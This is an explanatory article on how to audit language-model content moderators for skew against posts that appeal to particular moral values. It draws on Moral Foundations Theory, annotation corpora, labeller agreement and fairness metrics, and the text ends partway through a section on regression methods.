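# Moral value skew in language-model content moderation decisions

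## Background: model moderators and moral concerns

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules and what happens to those that do. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that by June 2026 AI did half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and that the share would grow before the end of the year.

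Such a system could have a *moral value skew*, meaning that it flags posts that appeal to one moral value, such as liberty, more often than posts that appeal to another, such as care, even though both sets of posts break the rules equally. Testing whether moderator models do this requires some knowledge of how they reach a verdict and how psychologists classify moral values.

### From post to flag

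A *moderator model* is a language model or classifier that judges whether a post breaks a platform's content policy, the rules on what users may not publish. The model takes the text of the post as input, sometimes with context such as the message the post replies to. It returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy. The model *flags* the post if the score is above a *threshold* that the platform chose beforehand. With a threshold of 0.80, the model flags a post that scores 0.81 but not one that scores 0.79.

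Flagging a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. The platform may remove a flagged post, hide it from most users, or send it to a human reviewer. It can also tie different actions to different scores, for instance by removing posts that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.80 and 0.95 to human review.

Moderator models acquire the policy in different ways. A *trained classifier* learns it from examples. Human *annotators* label thousands of posts as breaking the policy or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores come close to their labels. The classifier may never receive the policy's text, only labels that reflect how the annotators applied it. Meta's current system seems to rely on past human decisions in this way. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), the company switched from Google's Gemini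 to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions.

A *general language model* can do the same job without any moderation labels. The platform puts the written policy and the post into one prompt and asks the model for a verdict. Unless the policy defines words such as "harassment" or "degrading", the model interprets them according to its general training.

*Guard models* screen the prompts that users send to another AI system and the answers it gives back. Some are trained classifiers. Others, such as the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), apply a written policy that the developer supplies at the moment of classification, so the developer can change a rule by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's technical report, noted that large classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex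 risks. Models that apply a written policy can also take too much computing time to run on all content.

When a trained classifier shows moral value skew, the first possible cause to check is its labels, whereas for a general model with a written policy it is the model's own training and the wording of the policy.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a gardening forum bans threats. A member writes, "Tonight I am going to murder every slug in this garden", and the moderator model flags it. This is a *false positive*, a flag on a post that does not break the policy. Another member writes to a neighbour, "I know where you park. Shame if something happened to the car", and the model does not flag it. This is a *false negative*, a violation without a flag. If the forum lowers its threshold for flagging to catch the second post, it will also flag more harmless posts like the first.

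A false positive harms the writer, sometimes severely. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described Facebook and Instagram accounts that Meta's AI moderation had deleted by mistake. A false negative harms whoever the post was aimed at. A skew can affect either kind of error. A model might be too strict with harmless posts about liberty, or too lenient with real threats phrased in the language of care.

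### Moral Foundations Theory

Testing whether a model treats some moral values differently from others requires a list of values. Most of the research discussed here uses the list from Moral Foundations Theory, which the social psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong mainly through fast intuitions, which fall into a few kinds and have an evolved basis that culture then shapes. The theory describes and classifies what people treat as moral, but does not establish who is right.

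The original version had five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Older papers write "harm" for care, "ingroup" for loyalty and "purity" for sanctity. Liberty was added later, partly because libertarians objected that their core value was missing. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reports answers from thousands of self-described libertarians, who scored low on most of the existing scales. The researchers wrote 11 new items on liberty and put them to 3,732 people. The answers split into two clusters that correlated only weakly, at 0.27. One concerned economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth as they see fit. The other concerned lifestyle liberty, the freedom to do as one likes as long as nobody else's freedom suffers.

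The table gives an invented post for each of the six concerns, all about an imaginary dispute over a town's plan for a night-time curfew for teenagers.

| Concern | What it covers | Invented post |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering, protection of the weak | "Kids are getting hurt out there after midnight. Bring the curfew in before we lose one." |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, just reward | "Rich kids get a lift home and poor kids get a fine. How is that the same law?" |
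| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "This town looks after its own. Be there on Thursday and back your neighbours." |
| Authority | Respect for rank, order and tradition | "The police asked for this and so did the parents. Teenagers need to do as they are told." |
| Sanctity | Purity, decency, disgust | "The riverside used to be a decent place. What goes on there at night is filthy." |
| Liberty | Resistance to control | "No council is going to tell my family when to be home." |

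Each of these posts makes a *moral appeal*, meaning it uses a moral concern to support or condemn something. None of them breaks an ordinary policy against threats or hate speech, but they differ in vocabulary. "Filthy" appears in many real insults, and a model could react to the word rather than the concern behind it. Anyone measuring skew has to account for this.

The list has since changed again. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari et al., 2023) splits fairness into *equality* (equal treatment and outcomes) and *proportionality* (people getting what their effort or merit has earned). The fairness post in the table appeals to equality. A proportionality version might read, "My daughter has never broken a rule, so why is she paying for the troublemakers?" The accompanying questionnaire measures six concerns and has no liberty scale. In *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the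 World Values Survey community*, the theory's team counts liberty among the domains it is still exploring. So "the six moral foundations" can mean two different lists, and a study that uses the newer one provides no evidence about liberty.

### Moral concerns and political views

Much of the theory's fame comes from its claim about how moral concerns differ across American politics. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies, which examined the considerations people call morally relevant, their judgments of statements and scenarios, what they would refuse to trade away, and the words used in religious sermons. Liberals (in the American sense, the political left) relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five concerns more evenly.

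Average scores from Iyer and colleagues show the pattern, with libertarians and the two kinds of liberty added.

| Scale | Liberals | Conservatives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.68 | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| Fairness | 3.76 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| Loyalty | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.25 |
| Authority | 2.12 | 3.32 | 2.16 |
| Sanctity | 1.37 | 3.00 | 1.35 |
| Economic liberty | 2.32 | 3.88 | 4.27 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 3.89 | 3.51 | 4.47 |

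Conservatives score far above liberals on economic liberty but below them on lifestyle liberty. A moderator model that over-flagged appeals to liberty would therefore flag the right more in an argument about taxes and perhaps the left more in an argument about drugs. Fairness has a similar split. PsyPost (2024), summarising the results of Atari and colleagues, reported that liberals put more weight on equality and conservatives on proportionality.

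These scores come from visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website run by the theory's proponents. People find such a site because they care about the subject, and 61.5 percent of the American participants called themselves liberal. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) compared the website's data with 89 other samples totaling 33,804 people. The basic difference between liberals and conservatives also appeared in the other samples, but the website's figures looked inflated, and the pattern varied between countries, between Black and White respondents, and with interest in politics. In a plain-language summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas added that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all. The meta-analysis did not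 cover liberty.

### The critics and the reply

A stronger objection is that the questionnaires ask people how much abstract considerations matter to them, while the theory is about quick reactions to particular cases. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale showed British and American respondents pairs of short scenarios, each describing a violation of one of the original five concerns, and asked which was worse. The left's and the right's rankings of the 74 scenarios correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. In the same kind of comparison using the abstract questionnaire items, the American correlation was only 0.37.

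It is unclear which of these results apply to moderation. Posts are concrete, like the scenarios, but the scenarios were deliberately apolitical, and the posts that matter here are often entirely political. The safer interpretation is that people on the left and right may differ more in the moral language they use than in the moral concerns behind their judgments. Because a moderator model sees only the language, that difference would be enough to cause problems.

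Other critics doubt that there are separate concerns at all. Schein and Gray (2017) argue that people judge an act by how closely it matches a template of harm, in which someone hurts a vulnerable victim. On this view, conservatives and liberals share the template but disagree about where harm occurs. Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the SPSP blog that the experiments showed only that harm is the most common or most accessible concern, which few people dispute, and not that the other concerns reduce to it. They also objected that the samples were small, between 79 and 111 people, and that the analysis had counted moderates as conservatives. They conceded that judgments of harm are more common than the rest, at least in Western cultures, and that their own earlier writing had sometimes suggested that all the foundations weigh equally.

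Researchers can study skew without resolving this dispute, because they need categories that readers can apply to posts, and a post can appeal to authority whether or not the human mind has a separate faculty for authority. The harm theory does suggest examining judgments of harm, since content policies often forbid what is "harmful". If people with different politics disagree about what is harmful, the annotators who apply that word may disagree too, and so may the models that learn from them.

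### Three things that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the same six or seven words for moral concerns to describe a post's content, its labeler's outlook, and a model's survey answers. Studies exist of all three, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

The moral appeal is a property of the text, separate from the annotators' own values. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators marked which moral concerns appeared in 16,123 Reddit comments, and a separate questionnaire measured their own values. An annotator who cares little for authority can still see that the curfew post about obedience appeals to it.

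Those personal values become important when the task is to judge whether a post is offensive rather than to identify what it appeals to. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of online comments and then fill in the newer moral questionnaire, so that they could relate the ratings to the questionnaire answers.

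A model's expressed values are the answers it gives when a researcher questions it. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models rate how wrong it was, for example, for an employee to joke with competitors about his company's bad year. Most models rated violations of loyalty as less wrong than Americans did. This does not establish whether the same models would flag posts about loyalty more or less often, because rating a disloyal act is a different task from applying a harassment policy to a post that praises loyalty. Finding a skew in flags requires testing the moderation task itself.

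### Why a skew would matter

A content policy that mentions no party or cause can still burden one side of a political dispute more than the other if the sides argue in different moral terms. In the curfew example, with invented numbers, supporters and opponents each write 10,000 posts, all within the rules. Eighty percent of the supporters' posts appeal to care and the rest to liberty, while the opponents' proportions are reversed. If the moderator model wrongly flags 1 percent of the care posts and 3 percent of the liberty posts, supporters lose 140 posts and opponents lose 260.

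The size of that gap depends on the model's skew and on how closely moral language follows political lines. If each side used its favourite concern in six posts out of ten, the losses would be 180 and 220. Kivikangas and colleagues question how large the political differences are, which matters for moderation because a given skew favours either camp less when the link between concerns and camps is weaker. The skew would still be unfair to people who write about liberty, whatever their politics.

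Average error rates cannot reveal any of this. In both versions of the example the model wrongly flags 2 percent of all posts, and a model with no skew could have the same rate. In November 2026 Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the company's AI systems missed nuance and wrongly took down posts. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both of Meta's claims could be true of a model with a large moral value skew.

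## Identifying the moral appeal in a post

An audit for moral value skew compares flag rates between groups of posts, such as those that appeal to authority and those that appeal to care. Someone first has to sort the posts into these groups. Trained people often disagree about where a post belongs, and language models make different mistakes from people. Both kinds of error change the skew that an audit finds.

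### The codebook

Annotators work from written instructions. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published one set, the Moral Foundations Coding Guide, with their *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020). *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for tweets in four languages. In the adapted version, the annotator first decides whether a tweet expresses a moral attitude and labels it "non-moral" if it does not. Otherwise the annotator picks one to three moral labels, the most prominent first, and highlights the words that support each one. A tweet can express a moral attitude without an explicitly moral word, as when a fan shows loyalty by vowing to stick with a team whatever the score.

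Each of the five original concerns has a *virtue* label and a *vice* label, making ten in all: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity (the older name for sanctity) and degradation. A virtue label marks praise for good conduct or a call for it, and a vice label marks condemnation of bad conduct. In the curfew dispute, "Thank you to everyone who walks these kids home" would be labeled care and "Kids are getting hurt out there" would be labeled harm, though both appeal to the same concern. The harm label doesn't indicate whether the post itself does any harm. One tweet with that label in MFTCXplain reads, "No one should suffer just because they're different."

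Authority and subversion are harder to handle. Under the guide's general rule, "subversion" should mark posts that condemn disobedience, but the guide's definition of the label also covers rebellion itself. The Portuguese tweets in MFTCXplain date from the day in April 2020 when Brazil's justice minister resigned, and the words most typical of the subversion label there include "impeachment" and a hashtag used to demand that President Bolsonaro go. An auditor who merges the two labels into one authority group therefore mixes people who demand obedience with people who want the president out of office. If a moderator model were strict with one side and lenient with the other, the average for the merged group could look normal.

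Many posts make more than one moral appeal. For example, "The police want this curfew because children are getting hurt" appeals to both authority and care. Counting such posts in both groups makes the groups' flag rates more similar, because the same decisions count toward both. Excluding them avoids this but discards a lot of ordinary political argument.

Posts with no moral appeal serve as a baseline for how often a model flags posts on the same topic, but annotators do not always agree on which posts these are. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, give the example of a tweet saying that Freddie Gray, who died after his arrest by Baltimore police, was unarmed and that the police had beaten him. Harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral each got two annotators' votes, and authority and subversion got one each. Some of this disagreement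 is legitimate, since the tweet touches on both injury and police conduct. In other cases a label is probably a mistake, as when an annotator labelled "no justice, no peace" as degradation. Mokhberian and colleagues argue that the label sometimes depends on whether the annotator sides with the police.

### The Twitter, Reddit and news corpora

Most research on moral appeals in English relies on three collections of labelled text.

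| Corpus | Texts | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 35,108 tweets on seven topics | 23 trained people, 3 to 8 per tweet | Ten virtue and vice labels, plus non-moral |
| Reddit | 16,123 comments from 12 forums | 5 trained people, at least 3 per comment | Concerns without virtue and vice, with fairness split into equality and proportionality |
| News | 2,995 articles from 11 US outlets | 557 members of the public | One assigned concern at a time, without virtue and vice |

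The Twitter topics are Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set of hateful and offensive tweets. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) found that about 20 percent of the individual annotations mark care, 19 percent fairness, 14 percent authority, 14 percent loyalty, and 9 percent sanctity. A few annotators did most of the labelling, and some groups of annotators labelled no tweets in common. A difference between two groups of tweets can therefore come partly from who labelled them.

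For the news corpus, each annotator received 15 articles, each with one randomly chosen concern, and highlighted every passage that expressed that concern. A passage without a loyalty highlight may contain no appeal to loyalty, or nobody may have looked for one. The corpus is therefore a poor source of non-moral examples, and news prose is also very different from the posts that a platform moderates.

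### The missing liberty labels

None of the three corpora has a label for liberty. An annotator labeling the curfew post "No council is going to tell my family when to be home" would have to choose subversion, fairness or non-moral.

This seems to happen in practice. MFTCXplain has no liberty label either, and the five words most typical of its fairness tweets include the word for "freedom" in both Italian and Persian. The Italian list also includes "dictatorship". An audit that used such labels could not find a skew against liberty, and might report part of it as a skew against fairness or authority.

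Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024) partly filled the gap in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*. They paid nine crowd workers to rate each of the roughly 8,700 Black Lives Matter and election tweets in the Twitter corpus from 1 (strongly libertarian) to 9 (strongly oppressive), with a neutral score for tweets that were neither. They covered only these two topics because they lacked the money for more.

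These labels may overstate how often tweets express liberty or oppression. In each set, 82 percent of the tweets were labeled as expressing one or the other, whereas no other concern appears in much more than a fifth of the corpus's annotations. The workers used a sliding scale, so they may have recorded a slight lean where they would have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question. The wording may also have misled them, because they had to rate how far a tweet expressed a "Liberal" or "Oppressive" value, and to many Americans "liberal" means left-wing. Amazon's crowdsourcing service put agreement between the workers at 92 percent, but they could have misread the wording in the same way.

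More recent work has mostly avoided the problem. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, trained and tested a detector of moral appeals on nine datasets but left out liberty, because most of the datasets do not include it and those that do label it inconsistently. For now, anyone who wants to audit flags on posts that appeal to liberty will probably have to label a new set of posts.

### How far annotators agree

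Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared people and language models on all three corpora, using more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. For the news texts, they used a larger set of highlights than the one in the table above. For yes-or-no labels, their agreement statistic is twice the share of cases in which two annotators agree, minus one, so it is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree half the time.

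| Corpus | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Annotators agree most about care and least about authority on Twitter, but on Reddit they agree most about sanctity, and care is near the bottom. Much of this reversal may come from the agreement statistic, which also counts agreement that a concern is absent. Suppose two annotators each find sanctity in 5 comments out of 100 but pick different comments. They still agree that sanctity is absent from the other 90, which gives a score of 0.80. High scores for rare concerns are therefore weak evidence that people can recognise them.

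Using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, Ren and colleagues found that annotators of the Twitter corpus agreed clearly less on authority, loyalty and sanctity than on care and fairness. Much of the disagreement was predictable. Ren and colleagues trained one classifier that was given only the tweet and another that was also told which annotator's labels to predict. Adding the annotator's identity raised the average score from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100, with gains of 14 points for authority and 17 for sanctity but only 8 for care and 5 for fairness. Some annotators rarely marked any moral content. Two who both readily marked harm had opposite habits on fairness. Whether a tweet is labeled as authority thus depends quite heavily on who read it. The researchers had no data on the annotators' politics or values, so they could not explain these habits.

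### Errors of people and models

Skorski and Landowska needed correct labels to count errors, but the annotators disagreed too much for their labels to be treated as correct. They instead inferred the labels with a statistical model that jointly estimates how likely each text is to express a moral concern and how reliable each annotator is.

As an invented example of the estimate, suppose 20 percent of posts appeal to care, and each annotator marks care in half of the posts that do and in 5 percent of those that do not. Before anyone reads a given post, the odds that it appeals to care are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If one annotator marks care, the odds rise to 2.5, a probability of 71 percent, because that mark is ten times likelier when the appeal is there (50 percent against 5). If two others do not mark it, each "no" lowers the odds only by a factor of 50/95, because annotators often miss care.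 The probability falls to 41 percent, whereas a majority vote would have recorded "no care".

Skorski and Landowska then asked three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which of the five concerns each text expressed. In this task, a false negative is an appeal that the labeller missed, and a false positive is an appeal marked where there is none. The table gives both rates for the Twitter corpus as percentages, with false negatives first.

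| Concern | People | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 50.3 / 6.9 | 7.2 / 35.8 | 15.2 / 28.5 | 19.9 / 28.2 |
| Fairness | 43.5 / 6.2 | 9.3 / 25.8 | 28.6 / 8.7 | 22.8 / 11.5 |
| Loyalty | 46.9 / 8.6 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 22.9 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 27.7 |
| Authority | 53.1 / 13.4 | 14.7 / 25.3 | 24.6 / 11.1 | 23.9 / 18.0 |
| Sanctity | 59.1 / 7.3 | 7.8 / 12.2 | 26.7 / 3.8 | 16.1 / 9.2 |

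Across all three corpora, the models missed 19.4 percent of moral appeals, while people missed 52.7 percent. The models more often identified appeals that weren't there, at a rate of 16.1 percent compared with 10.1 percent for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models usually rank among the best quarter of annotators.

The differences between moral concerns matter more for an audit than the averages. On Twitter, all three models wrongly add the care label far more often than the sanctity label. If 30 of every 100 tweets appealed to care, Claude would find 28 of them but also add the label to 25 of the other 70, so nearly half of its care labels would be wrong. On Reddit, the same calculation gives a little over a quarter. Claude's most over-used label there is fairness, while DeepSeek misses 36 percent of fairness appeals but only 7 percent of care appeals. An auditor therefore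 cannot assume that a model's labelling errors on one platform will hold on another.

The estimated truth depends on annotators who miss a lot of moral content, so some of the appeals counted as "wrongly added" may be real. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert check a selection of posts in which a model had marked much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the model on most of them. But in one of their examples, a comment condemned a therapist for telling a friend things that she should have kept to herself, and Claude marked all five concerns, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Each label is defensible, but a post assigned to every group doesn't help in comparing them.

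Other studies found similar patterns. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models labelled 59 percent of 150 test passages as moralizing, when only 73 (49 percent) were. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), five models acting as annotators labelled care more consistently than sanctity, much as Ren and colleagues found with people.

### Hateful tweets and vice wording

MFTCXplain concentrates on posts near the line between harsh and hateful, which matter most to a moderation audit. It contains 3,000 tweets, of which 1,067 are in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. Slightly under half (1,453) count as hate speech, which Trager and colleagues define as offensive language against groups based on their social identity.

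Annotators rarely labeled a hateful tweet non-moral in any of the four languages. Most of the tweets condemned something, so vice labels far outnumbered virtue labels, and harm and degradation were the most common. Portuguese and Persian tweets more often accused a group of unfairness, while English and Italian tweets more often invoked degradation and betrayal. A minority of tweets used virtues such as loyalty or fairness to justify hostility to outsiders.

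Nearly all the tweets that were not hateful were moral too, so we cannot conclude that moral language sets hateful tweets apart. Tweets labelled non-moral account for only 433 of 25,342 words in the English part and none in the Persian part. Trager and colleagues had drawn most of the English tweets from a collection of offensive posts aimed at groups, where neutral remarks are scarce. Vice wording does not cleanly separate hateful tweets from harmless ones either, since in both English and Persian more of the tweets labelled cheating were harmless than hateful.

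Because vice is linked to hate, degradation tweets will usually include more real violations than care tweets. An accurate moderator model will therefore flag them more often even without any skew, so an audit needs to control for hateful content.

Trager and colleagues also tested two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on the same tweets. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.18 to 0.44 for the moral labels, where no score outside Italian exceeded 0.35. The scoring was lenient because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the labels that a person had given the tweet.

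These results seem inconsistent with models that outrank most human annotators. This is partly because the models here were older and weaker, and the task was harder, with ten labels instead of five. Fu and Rizoiu's detector scored 0.59 on these tweets when it had to name the concern and 0.47 when it also had to separate virtue from vice. A single graduate student labelled each of the English, Italian and Persian sets, so a low score there partly reflects disagreement with that student. The five annotators leaned liberal and were richer and better educated than their countries' averages. I would trust the gap between the two tasks more than the exact scores. A model can be fairly good at recognising hate speech and still be poor at naming the moral appeal in it.

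### When a filter removes the evidence

Some posts never get a label because a content filter blocks them first. In additional experiments, Skorski and Landowska sent the Twitter data to OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter rejected about 10 percent of it as abusive or sexual. (With the three models in their main results, moderation affected less than 1 percent of the data.)

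One rejected tweet used a racist insult about Black protesters, called for them to be locked up without bail, and included a pro-police hashtag. The filter rated it high for hate and medium for violence, and many platforms would also remove it. But the tweet also clearly appeals to authority, so an audit of how a moderator model treats authority posts has to include posts like this one.

A labelling model's filter can hide most of a skew by blocking a small share of the posts. Suppose a moderator model would flag 200 of 1,000 authority posts and 100 of 1,000 care posts, and the filter blocks 120 of those 200 and 20 of those 100. The auditor then finds 80 flags among the remaining 880 authority posts (9.1 percent) and 80 among the remaining 980 care posts (8.2 percent). The gap has shrunk from 10 points to less than one, although the filter removed only 7 percent of the posts. An auditor can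 avoid this by having people label the blocked posts. The rejections are worth keeping in any case, because the filter is itself a moderator model and each rejection is one of its flags.

### What mislabelling does to a measured skew

Even with every post in hand, wrong labels usually make a skew look smaller than it is. Suppose a moderator model flags 20 percent of authority posts and 10 percent of care posts, and 30 percent of the posts in each labelled group really belong to the other. The measured rates are then

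- authority group: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%
- care group: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%

and the 10-point gap shrinks to 4. In general, if a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of the other are in the wrong place, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). At 50 percent in each group it disappears. A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance, and finding one of 4 points takes roughly six times as many posts as finding one of 10. An audit that reports no skew may therefore only have had poor labels.

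If careful readers check a sample and find how many posts are in the wrong group, the auditor can correct for the shrinkage, here by dividing the measured 4 points by 0.4 to get 10. The margin of error also grows by a factor of 2.5, so the correction recovers the size of the gap but not the lost precision.

All this assumes that a mislabelled post is no more likely to be flagged than other posts that make the same moral appeal. That assumption fails if the same feature, such as angry wording, affects both the label and the flag. For example, a moderator model with no skew might flag 100 of 1,000 authority posts and 100 of 1,000 care posts. If a labeller mistakes anger for an appeal to authority and labels 50 of the flagged care posts as authority posts, the measured rates become 14.3 percent for authority and 5.3 percent for care. The labelling errors alone produce this 9-point gap. The risk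 is greatest when one language model both labels and judges the posts, since any word it gives too much weight will affect both decisions.

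## Measuring skew in flag decisions

After sorting posts by moral appeal, an auditor has to determine whether each post breaks the policy and whether the moderator model flagged it. The auditor can then calculate skew in several ways, which can give opposite results on the same posts.

### Four ways to compare two groups of posts

| Measure | What it compares between groups | What a gap would show |
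|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate gap | Flagged posts as a share of all posts | One group attracts more flags, for whatever reason |
| False-positive gap | Flagged harmless posts as a share of harmless posts | Writers who keep to the rules run a higher risk in one group |
| False-negative gap | Missed violations as a share of violations | Violations in one moral language stay up more often |
| Precision gap | Correct flags as a share of all flags | A flag is weaker evidence of a violation in one group |

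The flag-rate gap is the easiest measure to compute, because nobody has to decide which posts break the policy, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 posts that appeal to authority, 200 of which break the policy, and 1,000 that appeal to care, 100 of which break it. In both groups, the model catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless posts.

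| | Authority | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 180 of 200 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| Flag rate | 22% | 13.5% |
| Precision | 82% | 67% |

This model has no skew in its errors, but its flag rates differ by 8.5 points, only because the authority group contains twice as many violations. An auditor who looked only at flag rates would wrongly conclude that the model treats authority posts too harshly. Looking only at precision would suggest the opposite, since a third of the flags on care posts are wrong, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on authority posts.

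If the model wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless authority posts instead of 5, and nothing else changes, it flags 80 harmless authority posts and the group's flag rate rises to 26 percent. The model is now skewed, because a harmless post about authority is twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless post about care. But precision for authority drops to 69 percent, close to the 67 percent for care. A test that compares precision would therefore miss this skew, though it would have wrongly reported one in the even-handed model.

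### Why precision and error rates conflict

The trouble with precision is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties the measures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p the share of posts that break the policy, PPV the precision and FNR the false-negative rate. In the first version of the example, the formula gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.222 × 0.9 = 0.05 for the authority posts and 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 for the care posts. The first factor depends only on p. When p differs between two groups, precision and both error rates cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model never flags a harmless post.

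Suppose the platform in the example required equal precision of 67 percent. It could still catch 90 percent of the violations among authority posts, but it would have to flag 11.25 percent of the harmless ones. Or it could hold the false-positive rate at 5 percent and catch only 40 percent of the violations. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states more generally that when violation rates differ, catch rates and precision can both be equal only if false-positive rates differ.

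Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Their three conditions are that a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of a violation in both groups, that harmless cases have the same average score in both groups, and that violations also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal violation rates. They can hold approximately only if one of those two situations is approximately true.

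These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. As Chouldechova recounts, journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so ratings with equal precision for both groups had to have different error rates.

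The error rates measure moral value skew better than precision does, because they compare harmless posts with harmless posts and violations with violations. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates another weakness of precision with bank loans. In its example, some white applicants have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest 50 percent, while black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. A bank that lends to everyone above 90 percent applies one standard to all. Its black borrowers will still repay more often, which looks as though the bank had held them to a higher standard.

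### Borderline posts

Error rates have a milder version of the same problem, because some harmless posts are harder to judge than others. "Respect your elders" is harmless, and "Anyone who spits at a policeman deserves whatever he gets" may be too, but a good model would still score them differently.

Suppose 800 harmless posts appeal to authority, 200 of them harsh and 600 mild, and 900 harmless posts appeal to care, 100 of them harsh and 800 mild. The model wrongly flags 20 percent of harsh posts and 2 percent of mild posts, whichever value they appeal to. It therefore flags 52 of the authority posts (6.5 percent) and 36 of the care posts (4 percent). The false-positive rates differ by 2.5 percentage points even though the model flags equally harsh posts at the same rate in both groups.

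*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Fairness depends on whether the same standard applies to cases near the threshold, but an error rate averages over all cases, including the clear ones. In the paper's Florida data, black defendants had the higher false-positive rate. If courts detained everyone with at least a 25 percent risk of violent crime, equalising the rates would require a more lenient cut-off for black defendants and a stricter one for white defendants. To close the 2.5-point gap above, a platform would likewise need a higher threshold for authority posts than for care posts. It would then leave up a harsh authority post but flag an equally harsh care post, which is itself a moral value skew.

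The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless posts the auditor collects. A 5 percent rate on 800 authority posts falls to 2.5 percent if the auditor adds another 800 that thank the fire brigade and the model flags none of them. Two audits of the same model can therefore produce different rates because their posts come from different sources, such as heated arguments and everyday chatter.

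*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and argues that unequal false-positive rates are never enough to show unfair treatment. If the same accurate score and the same threshold apply to everybody, members of the worse-off group would not have faced a lower risk in the other group, so they have no reason to prefer belonging to it. This is persuasive for the harsh and mild posts above, because a harsh authority post and a harsh care post carry the same 20 percent risk. The argument does not settle cases where the writer could have lowered the risk by making the same point, just as harshly, in the language of care. Writers can change a post's moral appeal, unlike most groupings in this literature, so an auditor can test for such cases by rewriting the post.

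### Regression with controls

When the auditor has only posts that people really wrote, the usual method is a regression. It estimates how the odds of a flag change with the moral appeal while other features of the post stay fixed:

log odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁ × authority + b₂ × liberty + … + controls

Each concern except care, the baseline, has a variable that is 1 if the post appeals to it and 0 if not. If b₁ is 0.7, an authority post has about twice the odds of being flagged as a care post with the same controls. If the care post has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the authority post has roughly a 9.5 percent chance.

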